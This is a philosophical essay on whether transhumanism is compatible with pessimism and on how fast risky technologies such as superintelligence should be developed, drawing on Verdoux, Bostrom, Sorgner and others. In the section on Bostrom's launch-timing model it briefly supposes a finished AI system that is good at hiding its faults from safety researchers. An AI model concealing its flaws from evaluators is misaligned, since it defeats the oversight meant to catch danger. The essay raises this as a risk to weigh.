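Verdoux divides transhumanism into a descriptive claim and a normative one. The descriptive claim is that present and future technologies will make it possible to change people radically, by improving the abilities they have and adding new ones. The normative claim is that we ought to do what we can to create these technologies, and to create them sooner. Neither is a forecast of how things will turn out. Similarly, in a passage from a 2009 essay reprinted in First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, Mark Walker, a philosopher who defends the movement, explains that transhumanists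 hold that we ought to create posthumans but do not predict that we will.

### Bostrom's denial

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom develops the normative claim, whose core is the value of exploring posthuman ways of living. Some of these may be extremely good but closed to beings with our lifespans, brains and senses. He asks what Beethoven and Goethe would be like if they were still alive and healthy. They might have become "rigid old grumps" who talked only about their youth, or they might have reached a maturity we can barely imagine. Bostrom thinks the second possibility is serious enough to justify trying to find out, but he does not say it is likely.

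He sets three conditions for the project:

- global security: humanity avoids existential catastrophe
- technological progress: people develop tools to overcome ageing, disease and other biological limits
- wide access: ideally everyone, and not just a tiny elite, gets the chance to become posthuman

These conditions can conflict. People die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman, so wide access is a reason to hurry, though Bostrom adds "other things being equal". Security is a reason to slow down whenever haste is dangerous, and it takes priority because he calls it nonnegotiable. A transhumanist who accepts his conditions should therefore oppose a technology they believe would probably kill everyone, at least until someone makes it safer. Bostrom does not predict that people will meet the conditions.

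He also writes that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism", because people could misuse future technology to cause enormous harm, up to the extinction of intelligent life. Technology might also widen social inequality, or slowly wear away things that we care about but neglect in the pursuit of material gain, such as close relationships and ecological diversity.

Bostrom's grounds show only that a transhumanist need not expect technology to turn out well by default. This is too weak to show that transhumanism does not entail optimism, because most optimists admit that things could go wrong, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can still be very optimistic. To show that, one has to describe a transhumanist who can consistently expect the worst.

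The transhumanist writer Simon Young told Verdoux that "a pessimistic Transhumanist is a contradiction in terms". Verdoux records the remark in a note without an argument for it, but one is easy to supply. We ought to pursue something only if we expect it to do more good than harm. Transhumanists say we ought to pursue enhancement, so they must expect it to do more good than harm.

Whether we ought to do something depends on what else we could do. A surgeon can rightly recommend an operation that the patient will probably not survive if the patient will certainly die without it. Similarly, a pessimist about technology can be a transhumanist by believing, as Verdoux does, that every other option is worse.

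### The case against progress

Torres published the 2009 paper under the name Philippe Verdoux and turned against transhumanism only later. In the first half of the paper, Torres attacks the belief in progress that many transhumanists share.

Verdoux begins by counting the kinds of existential risk. Before 1945 there were only one or two, chiefly an asteroid or comet impact. Bostrom's 2002 list has 23, most of them man-made. Verdoux concludes that the number will have grown by a factor of 12 to 23 between 1945 and 2045, when Kurzweil expects the revolution in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to peak.

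This count shows little by itself, because it depends on how finely someone sorts the dangers. Listing engineered bacteria and engineered viruses separately would add a kind of risk without adding any risk. Four of Bostrom's 23 kinds are catch-alls for something unforeseen. Verdoux concedes that more kinds of risk need not mean a higher total, and so turns to published estimates:

- Leslie: a 30 per cent chance of extinction within 500 years
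- Bostrom: at least 25 per cent, which Verdoux takes to cover the next 100 years
- the astronomer Martin Rees: 50 per cent by the end of this century

Verdoux sees a clear upward trend in these estimates. If we spread Leslie's risk evenly over the five centuries, it comes to 1 − 0.70^(1/5), or about 7 per cent per century, which makes the three figures 7, 25 and 50 per cent. But all three were published between 1996 and 2004, and it is much more likely that three people disagreed than that the world became seven times as dangerous in eight years. The comparison with the more distant past is better evidence of a rise. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, so even the lowest estimate is far above the risk people faced before 1945.

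Verdoux also suggests that existential risk may be growing exponentially. The gravest risks come from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and transhumanists themselves say these fields are advancing exponentially. New dangers might eventually appear so fast that our destruction would be virtually certain, a point Verdoux calls an "existential risk singularity". But a technology can advance much faster than the danger it poses, especially if defences advance too. Torres (2009) admits in *Rational Capitulationism*, a summary of the paper for the IEET, that defences might keep pace, and calls the hypothesis "highly speculative".

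Verdoux also argues that when people tell the history of technology, they praise inventions for solving problems and forget that earlier inventions caused many of those problems. People once recommended petrol cars as a way to reduce pollution, because cars would rid the streets of horse manure. Torres adds that engineers will probably design better water filters to remove industrial toxins, and this will look like progress, although our distant ancestors had no such toxins in their water. Similarly, if we built an army of tiny robots to protect us from grey goo, we would be about as safe as we are now, when there is no grey goo.

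Verdoux also accuses Kurzweil of flattering modern life by comparing it with the short, poor and sickly lives of a few centuries ago. But primitivists, who want to give up civilisation, want to live as people did before farming. According to the anthropologist Mark Cohen, whose evidence includes ancient bones and studies of present-day hunter-gatherers, health declined after people took up farming and, for most people, did not clearly recover until the twentieth century. Cohen thinks city-dwellers in Europe between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-fed and shortest-lived people in history.

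This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that technology has steadily improved life since the Stone Age. It hardly affects Pinker's case, which relies on the past 250 to 300 years. Verdoux cites the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven to show that life got worse under farming, but Veenhoven also thinks that industrial society improved it. A transhumanist also doesn't need a theory of history. Verdoux reports that Bostrom had already advised transhumanists to speak of "technological development" instead of progress, because greater technological power does not necessarily make things better.

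### The safest unsafe path

In the second half of the paper, Verdoux defends transhumanism anyway, under the name "rational capitulationism". The argument runs as follows:

1. The transhumanist programme would make it more likely that we destroy ourselves.
2. The alternatives would almost certainly make it more likely still.
3. Anyone who wants to keep the increase as small as possible should therefore choose the transhumanist programme.

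Verdoux considers three alternatives. Societies could give up whole fields of research, such as nanotechnology, as Joy proposed. They could keep developing technology to change the world but not to change people, which is roughly Fukuyama's position. Or they could abandon industrial civilisation and go back to hunting and gathering.

Much of Verdoux's case against giving up whole fields comes from Walker. Walker argues that to be quite safe from genetic engineering, we would have to destroy the tools and the knowledge as well as stop new research. He compares this with the American prohibition of alcohol, which failed partly because so many people knew how to brew and had the equipment. Every country would also have to take part, and few would want to disarm without assurances that the others would too. Verdoux adds that a ban would drive research underground, and that amateurs working in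 secret are more dangerous than professionals in a controlled laboratory.

According to Verdoux, a ban on changing people would have the same problem, and people who enhanced themselves illegally might surpass everyone else. Fukuyama also offers no plan for technologies that can both cure and kill. Hunting and gathering could not feed today's population, and Verdoux finds the suffering that returning to it would cause too repugnant to consider.

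### Testing the premises

Verdoux treats the first premise as obvious, but it is unclear what we should compare the transhumanist programme with. Fukuyama would also allow engineered organisms and nanomachines, so long as nobody used them to alter people. Most of the danger that Verdoux attributes to transhumanism would therefore exist under Fukuyama's policy too. Transhumanists would also enhance people, and Verdoux thinks that cleverer people would handle the other dangers better. If that is right, the programme might lower the risk compared with carrying on without it.

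Enhancement could also add dangers. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs (2023) associates gene editing with growing global insecurity and discusses whether it might be a "black ball", Bostrom's term for an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. A state that feared its rivals were breeding cleverer soldiers or scientists might neglect safety to keep up. Verdoux does not weigh such a race against the benefits of greater intelligence.

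The second premise depends mainly on the claim that bans drive research underground. Even if they do, a ban can still reduce the total risk, because fewer people will do the research. Suppose that 1,000 legal laboratories each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that a ban would leave only 50 secret ones, each ten times as dangerous. The yearly risk is then roughly:

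- without the ban: 1,000 × 0.00001 = 1 per cent
- with the ban: 50 × 0.0001 = 0.5 per cent

The ban would make things worse only if more than 100 secret laboratories survived. These numbers are invented, but Verdoux gives none, and one needs some idea of them to conclude that a ban would backfire. Researchers working in secret would also have fewer published results, such as the Australian mousepox team's, to learn from.

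The case against returning to hunting and gathering does not support the second premise. Most people would starve, which is an excellent moral reason to reject the idea, but the premise is about the chance that humanity destroys itself. A few million hunter-gatherers could not build a nuclear weapon or engineer a plague. The collapse needed to reach that state might be very dangerous, but Verdoux would have to show that it was more dangerous than the transhumanist programme.

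Torres's summary conflates two other objections to relinquishment, that it would be dangerous and that nobody could make it work. Torres calls giving up a whole field of technology "entirely implausible" and then chooses transhumanism by elimination. But if nobody could carry out relinquishment, it wouldn't be an option, and its dangers would be irrelevant. The relevant question is whether trying and partly succeeding would be better than not trying, and the laboratory example suggests that it could be.

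An argument by elimination also works only if the list of alternatives is complete. Societies might ban the most dangerous research while allowing drugs that improve memory, or postpone both for a few decades. Verdoux's argument is reasonable against permanent, total bans but much weaker against these mixed policies.

### Walker's wiser successors

Walker expects more and more people to gain the means of destroying civilisation, particularly through biotechnology, so he thinks a future with only humans in it will probably end in extinction. He accepts that creating posthumans may be very dangerous, but thinks that not trying is more dangerous. He argues that we fear people will misuse technology because they can be stupid or vicious, and that posthumans who were cleverer and more virtuous than us would be less likely to misuse it.

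In a reply to Walker, The New Atlantis objects that it is close to a tautology to say that wiser and better beings would act more wisely and do better things. This leaves open whether we would manage to create such beings, or would recognise posthuman virtue if we saw it. Walker also supposes that posthumans would have little more capacity for evil than humans will soon have anyway, because one cannot do much worse than destroy civilisation. The New Atlantis calls this a failure of imagination, since advances in neuroscience could also make new kinds of pain and degradation possible. Bostrom would agree that some outcomes are worse than extinction.

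A reader who commented on the reply pointed out a further gap. We may well need new technology to deal with the dangers of existing technology, but it does not follow that we need to re-engineer people, since increasingly intelligent machines could extend our intelligence instead. The reader also asked why the wisest and best people do not already run the world, and why they would be more likely to do so if they were made in a laboratory. Elise Bohan's more recent book about a superhuman future may have a similar gap. According to the bookseller ABC, Bohan argues that we will need more technology to survive nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and unaligned AI. But that technology could include vaccines and better detectors, which would not make anyone posthuman.

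### Recommending a path that will probably fail

Even if Verdoux and Walker are wrong about the risks, their position may still be consistent, and consistency is all that one needs to refute Young. Suppose that someone accepts these figures:

- the transhumanist path: a 30 per cent chance of survival and a 70 per cent chance of disaster
- the best alternative: a 20 per cent chance of survival and an 80 per cent chance of disaster

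This person should recommend the transhumanist path, at least if survival is all that matters, and should also expect it to end in disaster. These two positions are consistent. Torres described a similar attitude in 2009 as theoretical pessimism combined with practical optimism, which means doubting that we will survive but working hard to improve the odds.

Most people, however, care about more than survival. Let a future in which humans survive be worth 100, and let V be the value of one in which posthumans survive. The transhumanist path then has the higher expected value only if 0.30 × V is more than 0.20 × 100, so V must exceed about 67. Someone who thinks posthuman life would be hollow should prefer the alternative, despite its lower chance of survival.

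So a pessimistic transhumanist must still believe that a good posthuman future is possible and that technology could take us there. This belief is close to the weakest form of optimism on Danaher's scale, and it is all Bostrom needs for the example of Beethoven and Goethe. A person could avoid even this belief by holding only that people have a right to alter themselves, whatever the outcome. But that position would give them no reason to accept Verdoux's claim that we ought to bring the technologies about.

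### Sorgner's positive pessimism

Verdoux is pessimistic about survival, while the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, whose version of transhumanism draws on Nietzsche, is pessimistic about life. In *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* (2021), Sorgner largely accepts Schopenhauer's view that we spend our lives wanting things, enjoy them briefly once we get them, and then want something else. We pass much of our time in traffic jams, waiting rooms and meetings. Technology has reduced poverty and lengthened lives, and he expects it to relieve more suffering, but not to change the overall balance. He calls this "positive pessimism".

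Danaher (2023), in *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, replies that it makes little sense to call yourself a techno-optimist unless you think people can overcome most of the suffering in life. He also doubts that life is so bad. In surveys around the world, most people say they are satisfied with their lives, and many who suffer a serious illness find meaning again. Danaher trusts them to judge their own lives better than a philosopher could. He concludes that transhumanism is more compelling when combined with techno-optimism, but only "within reason", because it is very hard to show that the good will prevail across the whole universe forever.

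"More compelling" is a weaker claim than Young's. A pessimistic transhumanism might attract fewer followers and still be consistent.

Sorgner replies in *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture* by appealing to religion. There are about 450 million Buddhists, 1.2 billion Hindus and 2.5 billion Christians, and he reads all three traditions as teaching that suffering is the basic human condition. This is poor evidence about how people's lives are going, because a Buddhist can believe that life is suffering and still truthfully tell a pollster that she is content. Danaher has better evidence, although he notes that people in poorer regions are less satisfied. But Sorgner does not have to win this argument to be a consistent transhumanist, since making a hard life more bearable is reason enough to want better technology.

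Other critics find Sorgner too optimistic. In *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, Nyholm criticizes Sorgner's earlier book *On Transhumanism* for playing down existential risk. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had argued that human moral feelings evolved for life in small groups and cannot cope with climate change or powerful weapons. They therefore wanted scientists to develop drugs or other treatments that would make people more moral. Sorgner rejected the idea because governments might have to force such treatment on everyone, which reminded him of the Third Reich. Nyholm shares the worry about coercion but asks what Sorgner would do about the dangers that led Persson and Savulescu to propose the treatments.

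In 2004 Fukuyama called transhumanism the most dangerous idea in the world. Nyholm suggests that the label might better fit being very enthusiastic about new technology without ever asking whether people are fit to handle it. He recalls a night in 1983 when a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack. The rules required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report the warning immediately up the chain of command, but he broke them because he judged it was probably a false alarm.

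Sorgner thus calls himself a pessimist but counts as a techno-optimist on Nyholm's account. Both descriptions can be right, because he thinks that life is mostly hard and that technology will mostly help. Bostrom is nearly the opposite, since he has high hopes for posthuman life but strongly fears that we will not survive to reach it.

Nyholm explains this combination partly as a change over time, from Bostrom's early enthusiasm for transhumanism to his later worries about superintelligence. But *Existential Risks* appeared in 2002, a year before *Transhumanist Values*. When an audience member at a 2021 symposium objected that both attitudes run through all of Bostrom's work, Nyholm agreed but maintained that the optimistic essays had drawn the most attention at first.

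### Classic and European transhumanism

Sorgner (2026), in *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter*, answers part of Nyholm's question by denying that AI is an existential risk. He distinguishes four kinds of transhumanism. He names Julian Huxley, Max More and Bostrom as the leading figures of three, and himself as the founder of the fourth, Euro-Transhumanism. In his account, Bostrom's "classic" transhumanism spread from Oxford to Silicon Valley, where its champions include Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, and it combines an ideal of human perfection with libertarian politics, talk of immortality and fear of AI. Euro-Transhumanists aim for longer healthy lives and have no single ideal of perfection. Sorgner also wants a European public institution to collect personal data and use the profits to pay for health insurance.

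The grouping is rather loose. Bostrom wanted everyone to have access to enhancement and listed growing inequality, not a typical libertarian worry, among the dangers of technology. Sorgner himself notes that Musk concentrates on existential risk and Thiel on longevity.

According to Sorgner, all four kinds of transhumanism share the principle that we should go well beyond our present limits, because becoming posthuman would probably improve our lives. This belief is optimistic about what posthuman life would be like, but it doesn't imply that we will reach it. Someone can be sure that posthuman life would be better and still expect humanity to die out first.

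Sorgner's argument about AI is less convincing. He thinks that calling AI an existential risk implies that machines will soon match or exceed all human abilities. He doesn't expect this, because no machine is yet alive, let alone conscious or able to form intentions. He would start to believe in digital intentions if a self-driving car decided to visit the North Sea for the fresh air. But a machine can help cause a catastrophe without being alive or wanting anything, as Petrov's faulty warning system shows. Sorgner also concedes that nobody can rule out digital life or consciousness. If the risk depends on what the evidence warrants, the claim that the danger is not close is not enough to dismiss it.

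Sorgner suspects that classic transhumanists talk about superintelligence partly to distract people from the question of who owns their data. He offers no evidence of this motive, and someone could worry about both superintelligence and data ownership.

### What transhumanists tend to believe

A doctrine can be compatible with pessimism even if almost everyone who holds it is an optimist. The relevant surveys mostly polled members of transhumanist organisations or readers of their publications who chose to reply, so they may not represent transhumanists in general.

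More than 1,100 members of the World Transhumanist Association answered its surveys in 2004 and 2005. Hughes (2007) says in *H+ and Religion* that one aim was to find ten statements that people could use to tell whether they were transhumanists. Hughes (2013) reports in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* that support for transhumanism was closely associated with support for cognitive enhancement, radically longer lives, genetic choice and mind uploading. These are views about what people should be able to do, so a pessimist about technology could hold all of them.

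The 2013 survey also asked about singularitarianism, which Hughes associates with belief in a future event that transforms everything. Almost half of the respondents supported both views to some extent, and a quarter supported transhumanism alone. About a third of those who supported transhumanism therefore did not support singularitarianism, its best-known forecast.

Transhumanists seem confident that technology will advance quickly. In IEET's *Tech Pace Fast, Opposition Uncertain* (2010), an overwhelming majority of those polled expected emerging technologies to keep developing quickly for another two decades, though they disagreed about how strongly other people would oppose human enhancement. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, describes a survey from the same year whose 818 respondents wanted more intelligence, longer lives and more personal freedom. A transhumanist could want these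 things and expect rapid change without expecting to get what they want or thinking the change will be good.

In *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, the critic Reynolds (2008) reports the most direct sign of pessimism. Almost a third of respondents to another World Transhumanist Association survey expected emerging technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds takes this to mean that many transhumanists happily promote technologies they expect to do great harm. If so, many transhumanists are the kind of people Young considers impossible. But some respondents may have taken "cataclysmic" to mean only sudden and enormous, and those who did expect harm may have thought, like Verdoux, that the alternatives were worse.

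There is open disagreement, at least about AI. *Transhumanism and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, places Ben Goertzel, the president of the transhumanist association Humanity+, among those who think the existential risk is low or nonexistent. The essay also describes people at the other extreme, who want to halt AI development immediately to avoid extinction.

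## Whether to speed technology up or hold it back

People who want the same posthuman future can disagree about whether to hurry towards it, because more people will die before it arrives if it is delayed, but haste may prevent it from ever arriving. Bostrom gave weight to both concerns in *Transhumanist Values*. He counted 150,000 deaths a day, which is about 55 million for each year of delay, but his "nonnegotiable" demand for safety, taken literally, would justify any length of delay for the smallest reduction in risk. Choosing a policy requires deciding how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

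### The price of a delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, worked out a price from a utilitarian point of view. While people put off settling space, stars are burning whose energy could have supported happy lives, and even a second's delay loses a huge number of them. This looks like an argument for the greatest possible speed. But galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can probably change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Suppose that a good future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. Then:

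- lowering existential risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years of that future in expectation
- starting ten years late loses at most ten years of it

Bostrom held that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, and that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its speed.

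How much delay is worth accepting to reduce existential risk depends on how long the future would last. If it would last only 1,000 years, a reduction of one percentage point is worth about ten years of delay. The calculation also leaves out the risk of waiting. Suppose that nuclear weapons and engineered plagues carry an existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and that a new technology would end both dangers. Waiting ten years would then add about one percentage point of risk, enough to cancel the reduction. So someone who cares only about safety may still want to develop the technology sooner.

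*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares two kinds of risk in deciding when to launch a superintelligence. Background risk builds up every year, while launching the system carries a one-off risk that falls as researchers learn more. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows faster, in proportion, than background risk reduces the chance of surviving until then. If another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90 to 91 per cent, a proportional rise of about 1.1 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if the background risk is below about 1.1 per cent a year. Binder was surprised at how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

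### If only people now alive count

*Astronomical Waste* mostly counts everyone who might ever live. On a person-affecting view, our actions matter only for their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create happy people is no loss. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age, because it is not enough for humanity to reach the stars if everybody now alive has died first.

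Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates what follows. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people now die every day. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person another 40 years. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when:

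(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 per cent

If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

A person who may wait has a harder choice. Suppose that a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But one person in 40 dies during that year, and each of them loses an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, which also comes to two percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly balance, so the best delay is short. These are some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives:

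| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow research favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast research does so because the work is soon done. In the example of the 20 per cent risk, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about six months. In 2003 Bostrom put the figure at ten million years. The two figures differ because he changed whose interests he was counting, not because he changed his mind about the danger.

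The results are also sensitive to how people value their own future. Take a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year:

- if all years of life count equally, launch at once
- if people discount future years by 3 per cent a year, wait 29 years
- if they discount and life after the launch would be twice as good, launch at once
- if, in addition, each extra year matters less to someone who already has many, wait 4.4 years

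Such a model shows that a high risk of death can be acceptable to people who expect to die anyway and who value a very long life nearly in proportion to its length. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch date than people who are young and comfortable. The model should not be used to choose an actual launch date.

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test the real thing and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, reaching 14 per cent. It then falls at 25 per cent a year for another year, reaching about 10 per cent, at which point he would launch. These rates are assumptions, and the risk might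 fall much less in the early months if the finished system were good at hiding its faults.

In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as a case for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label is partly fair, because in many of the scenarios the best plan is to build the AI system sooner than the world otherwise would. But Bostrom also wants a pause before its release, and he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

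On the forum LessWrong, several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also objected that people now alive care about their children and about whether humanity continues, so a model that counts only their own years of life does not represent even their interests. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but regards it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which a person unsure about ethics gives each plausible theory some votes. It is reasonable to study one theory this way, but the 97 per cent figure then reflects only the person-affecting view, not a judgement that weighs all the plausible theories.

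Another reader objected that the model treats death as the worst outcome, although a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If every failed launch led to a life as bad as the good life is good, the limit would fall from 97 per cent to under 49. A third reader asked why the model treats medical research without superintelligence as a side issue. Bostrom agrees that such research could change the answer. He writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years might make sense, because most of them would still be alive to benefit.

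### Choosing the order

Since 2002 Bostrom has also recommended changing the order in which technologies arrive. He doubted that anyone could enforce a complete ban on a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could affect how soon it arrived. This approach, called differential technological development, means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In biology, for example, vaccines and sensors should come before new ways of making weapons.

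Order can matter even if people will eventually invent everything. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help to control nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose that each carries a 10 per cent existential risk, but that superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 2 per cent. The total risk is then:

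- superintelligence first: 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8 per cent
- nanotechnology first: 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19 per cent

But if building superintelligence early doubled its own risk to 20 per cent, the first total would rise to 21.6 per cent and the other order would be better. The policy therefore requires fairly good estimates of the dangers from machines that nobody has built.

In 2013 Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad or drift in space for a long time, but if it burns only enough fuel to hover, it crashes when the fuel runs out. He concluded that humanity should look for a safe path to technological maturity instead of trying to make its present condition last. The comparison is apt if today's dangers keep accumulating and only more technology can end them. It also assumes that humanity can reach a safe state, and it leaves open how fast technology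 should advance.

Controlling the order in which technologies are developed is difficult. The same research often serves both attack and defence, as the Australian mousepox experiment showed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that people can steer a technology while it is new but do not yet know its effects, and that by the time they do, it is hard to change. Laboratories, firms and governments also compete, so one that holds back may only let another go first. Bostrom accepts that the task is hard but thinks some choices are clear. He sees no need for a cheaper way to enrich uranium, for instance, because the small saving on nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build.

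### The urn of inventions

Developing technologies in a good order may not be enough to handle some dangers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. People have never drawn a black ball, which would by default destroy their civilisation, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

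His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, a battery and two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and governments could not have removed all the glass and batteries. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, the few people who did would be able to.

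Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have many different motives, including in a few cases the wish to destroy. By "devastation" he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade. That threshold is far short of an existential catastrophe. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

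Bostrom opposes stopping all research. He thinks doing so would be nearly impossible and, if it succeeded, would itself be an existential catastrophe. He also expects little from making people kinder. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one such person may be enough. A general defence would require far better policing and, for dangers from states, strong global governance.

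To show what that policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers watch the recordings it selects. The system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often misread Bostrom as wanting this in every case, when he ties it to particular black balls. Bostrom gives no verdict on whether to build the system, but he says that a general ability to deal with such inventions would require worldwide surveillance in real time, and that in some cases it would have to be in place before the invention.

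The obvious objection is that the system could do more harm than it prevents, and Bostrom himself lists the dangers. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The low bar for "devastation" strengthens this objection. Suppose the system would prevent a 20 per cent chance of devastation, one such disaster in ten would be permanent, and the system has a 3 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. It would then remove two percentage points of existential risk and add three. By the rule of *Astronomical Waste*, it would be a mistake even though it would probably save a great many lives.

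### The case for going faster

Max More bases his argument on the harm that caution does. After a 2004 Extropy Institute summit criticised the precautionary principle, he developed an alternative, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). Strong forms of the precautionary principle require people who want to introduce a technology to show that it is safe, whereas More puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. He wants them to count the benefits lost through a restriction, treat natural and man-made risks alike, and keep any restriction in proportion to the probable harm. He argues that if the precautionary principle had been applied in the past, it would have kept people from using chlorinated water, X-rays and electricity.

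This is a good objection to anyone who counts only the harms of new technology. It fits existential risk less well, because More also wants people to deal with "known and proven threats" before hypothetical ones, and with immediate threats before distant ones. An existential catastrophe is hypothetical until it happens. In 1942 it made sense to stop and calculate whether the atmosphere could catch fire, even though that threat was hypothetical and the war was a known one. More does put irreversible harms ahead of temporary ones, which favors giving existential risks priority, but he doesn't say what to do when a threat is both irreversible and uncertain. His policy rests on the premise that people can usually learn from a mistake and repair it.

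Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, goes further. The movement began online in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon argues that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use more energy, and that people should help intelligence grow and spread, whether in living bodies or in machines. He also fears that safety rules would put AI under the control of a few governments and companies. His case for acceleration therefore assumes that more intelligence is good in almost any form, and that central control is more dangerous than the technology. Central control is a serious worry, as the Panopticon shows. But it does not follow from physics that more intelligence is good in almost any form, since a civilisation of unconscious machines could capture a great deal of energy without anyone being better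 off.

Andreessen, who admires the movement, also argues in his manifesto that deaths are a form of murder if AI could have prevented them had nobody slowed it down. Bostrom counts these deaths too in the 2026 paper, but he also counts the people a reckless launch would kill. Andreessen can leave those people out only because he thinks there is no such risk.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a middle course in a 2023 essay called *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. It would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. This is differential technological development with a strong distrust of central authority. It rests on the premise that defence can keep up with attack if enough people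 work on it, which may be true of viruses but is much less certain for a superintelligent opponent. In 2025 Buterin suggested hardware controls as a fallback for AI. In an emergency, they would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two, though this would need the kind of global coordination that d/acc is otherwise meant to avoid.

### Giving a technology up

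Joy wanted to relinquish whole fields of research, and Verdoux answered that bans would drive the work underground. The argument is now mostly about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing centres it needs and research into better algorithms. Their programme is still transhumanist, but it puts human enhancement before superintelligence. By Bostrom's account, they seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay, and would first create genetically engineered geniuses to help make it safe.

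Their disagreement with Bostrom is mainly about risk and the pace of research. In his simplest model, nobody should ever launch if the risk stays at 99 per cent, even when only people now alive count. If that risk instead fell by 10 per cent a year, the best delay would be about 16 years. So someone who thinks doom is almost certain and research is making no progress can accept his person-affecting premises and still support a ban.

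Any such ban rests on the assumption that the danger is great enough to justify giving up the benefits for now, and that officials can recognise a dangerous system before anyone builds it. A ban in one country also rests on an assumption about what other countries will do, since an American law does not bind Chinese laboratories.

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries, or into secret military programmes if the rules exempted national security. Chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. He prefers that a leading developer pause and use its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves little time. A worldwide agreement could last much longer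 and, unlike a national law, would stop work from moving to other countries. It would also be the hardest pause to lift, because the work could not continue anywhere.

How much harm a temporary ban would do depends on whether one counts future people or only those alive now. The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* implies that a worldwide ban of 50 years would lose only 50 years out of a billion, so even a minute reduction in existential risk would justify it. But about 70 per cent of the people now alive would die before the ban ended, at the death rate in the 2026 model.

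## From enormous stakes to a rule for setting priorities

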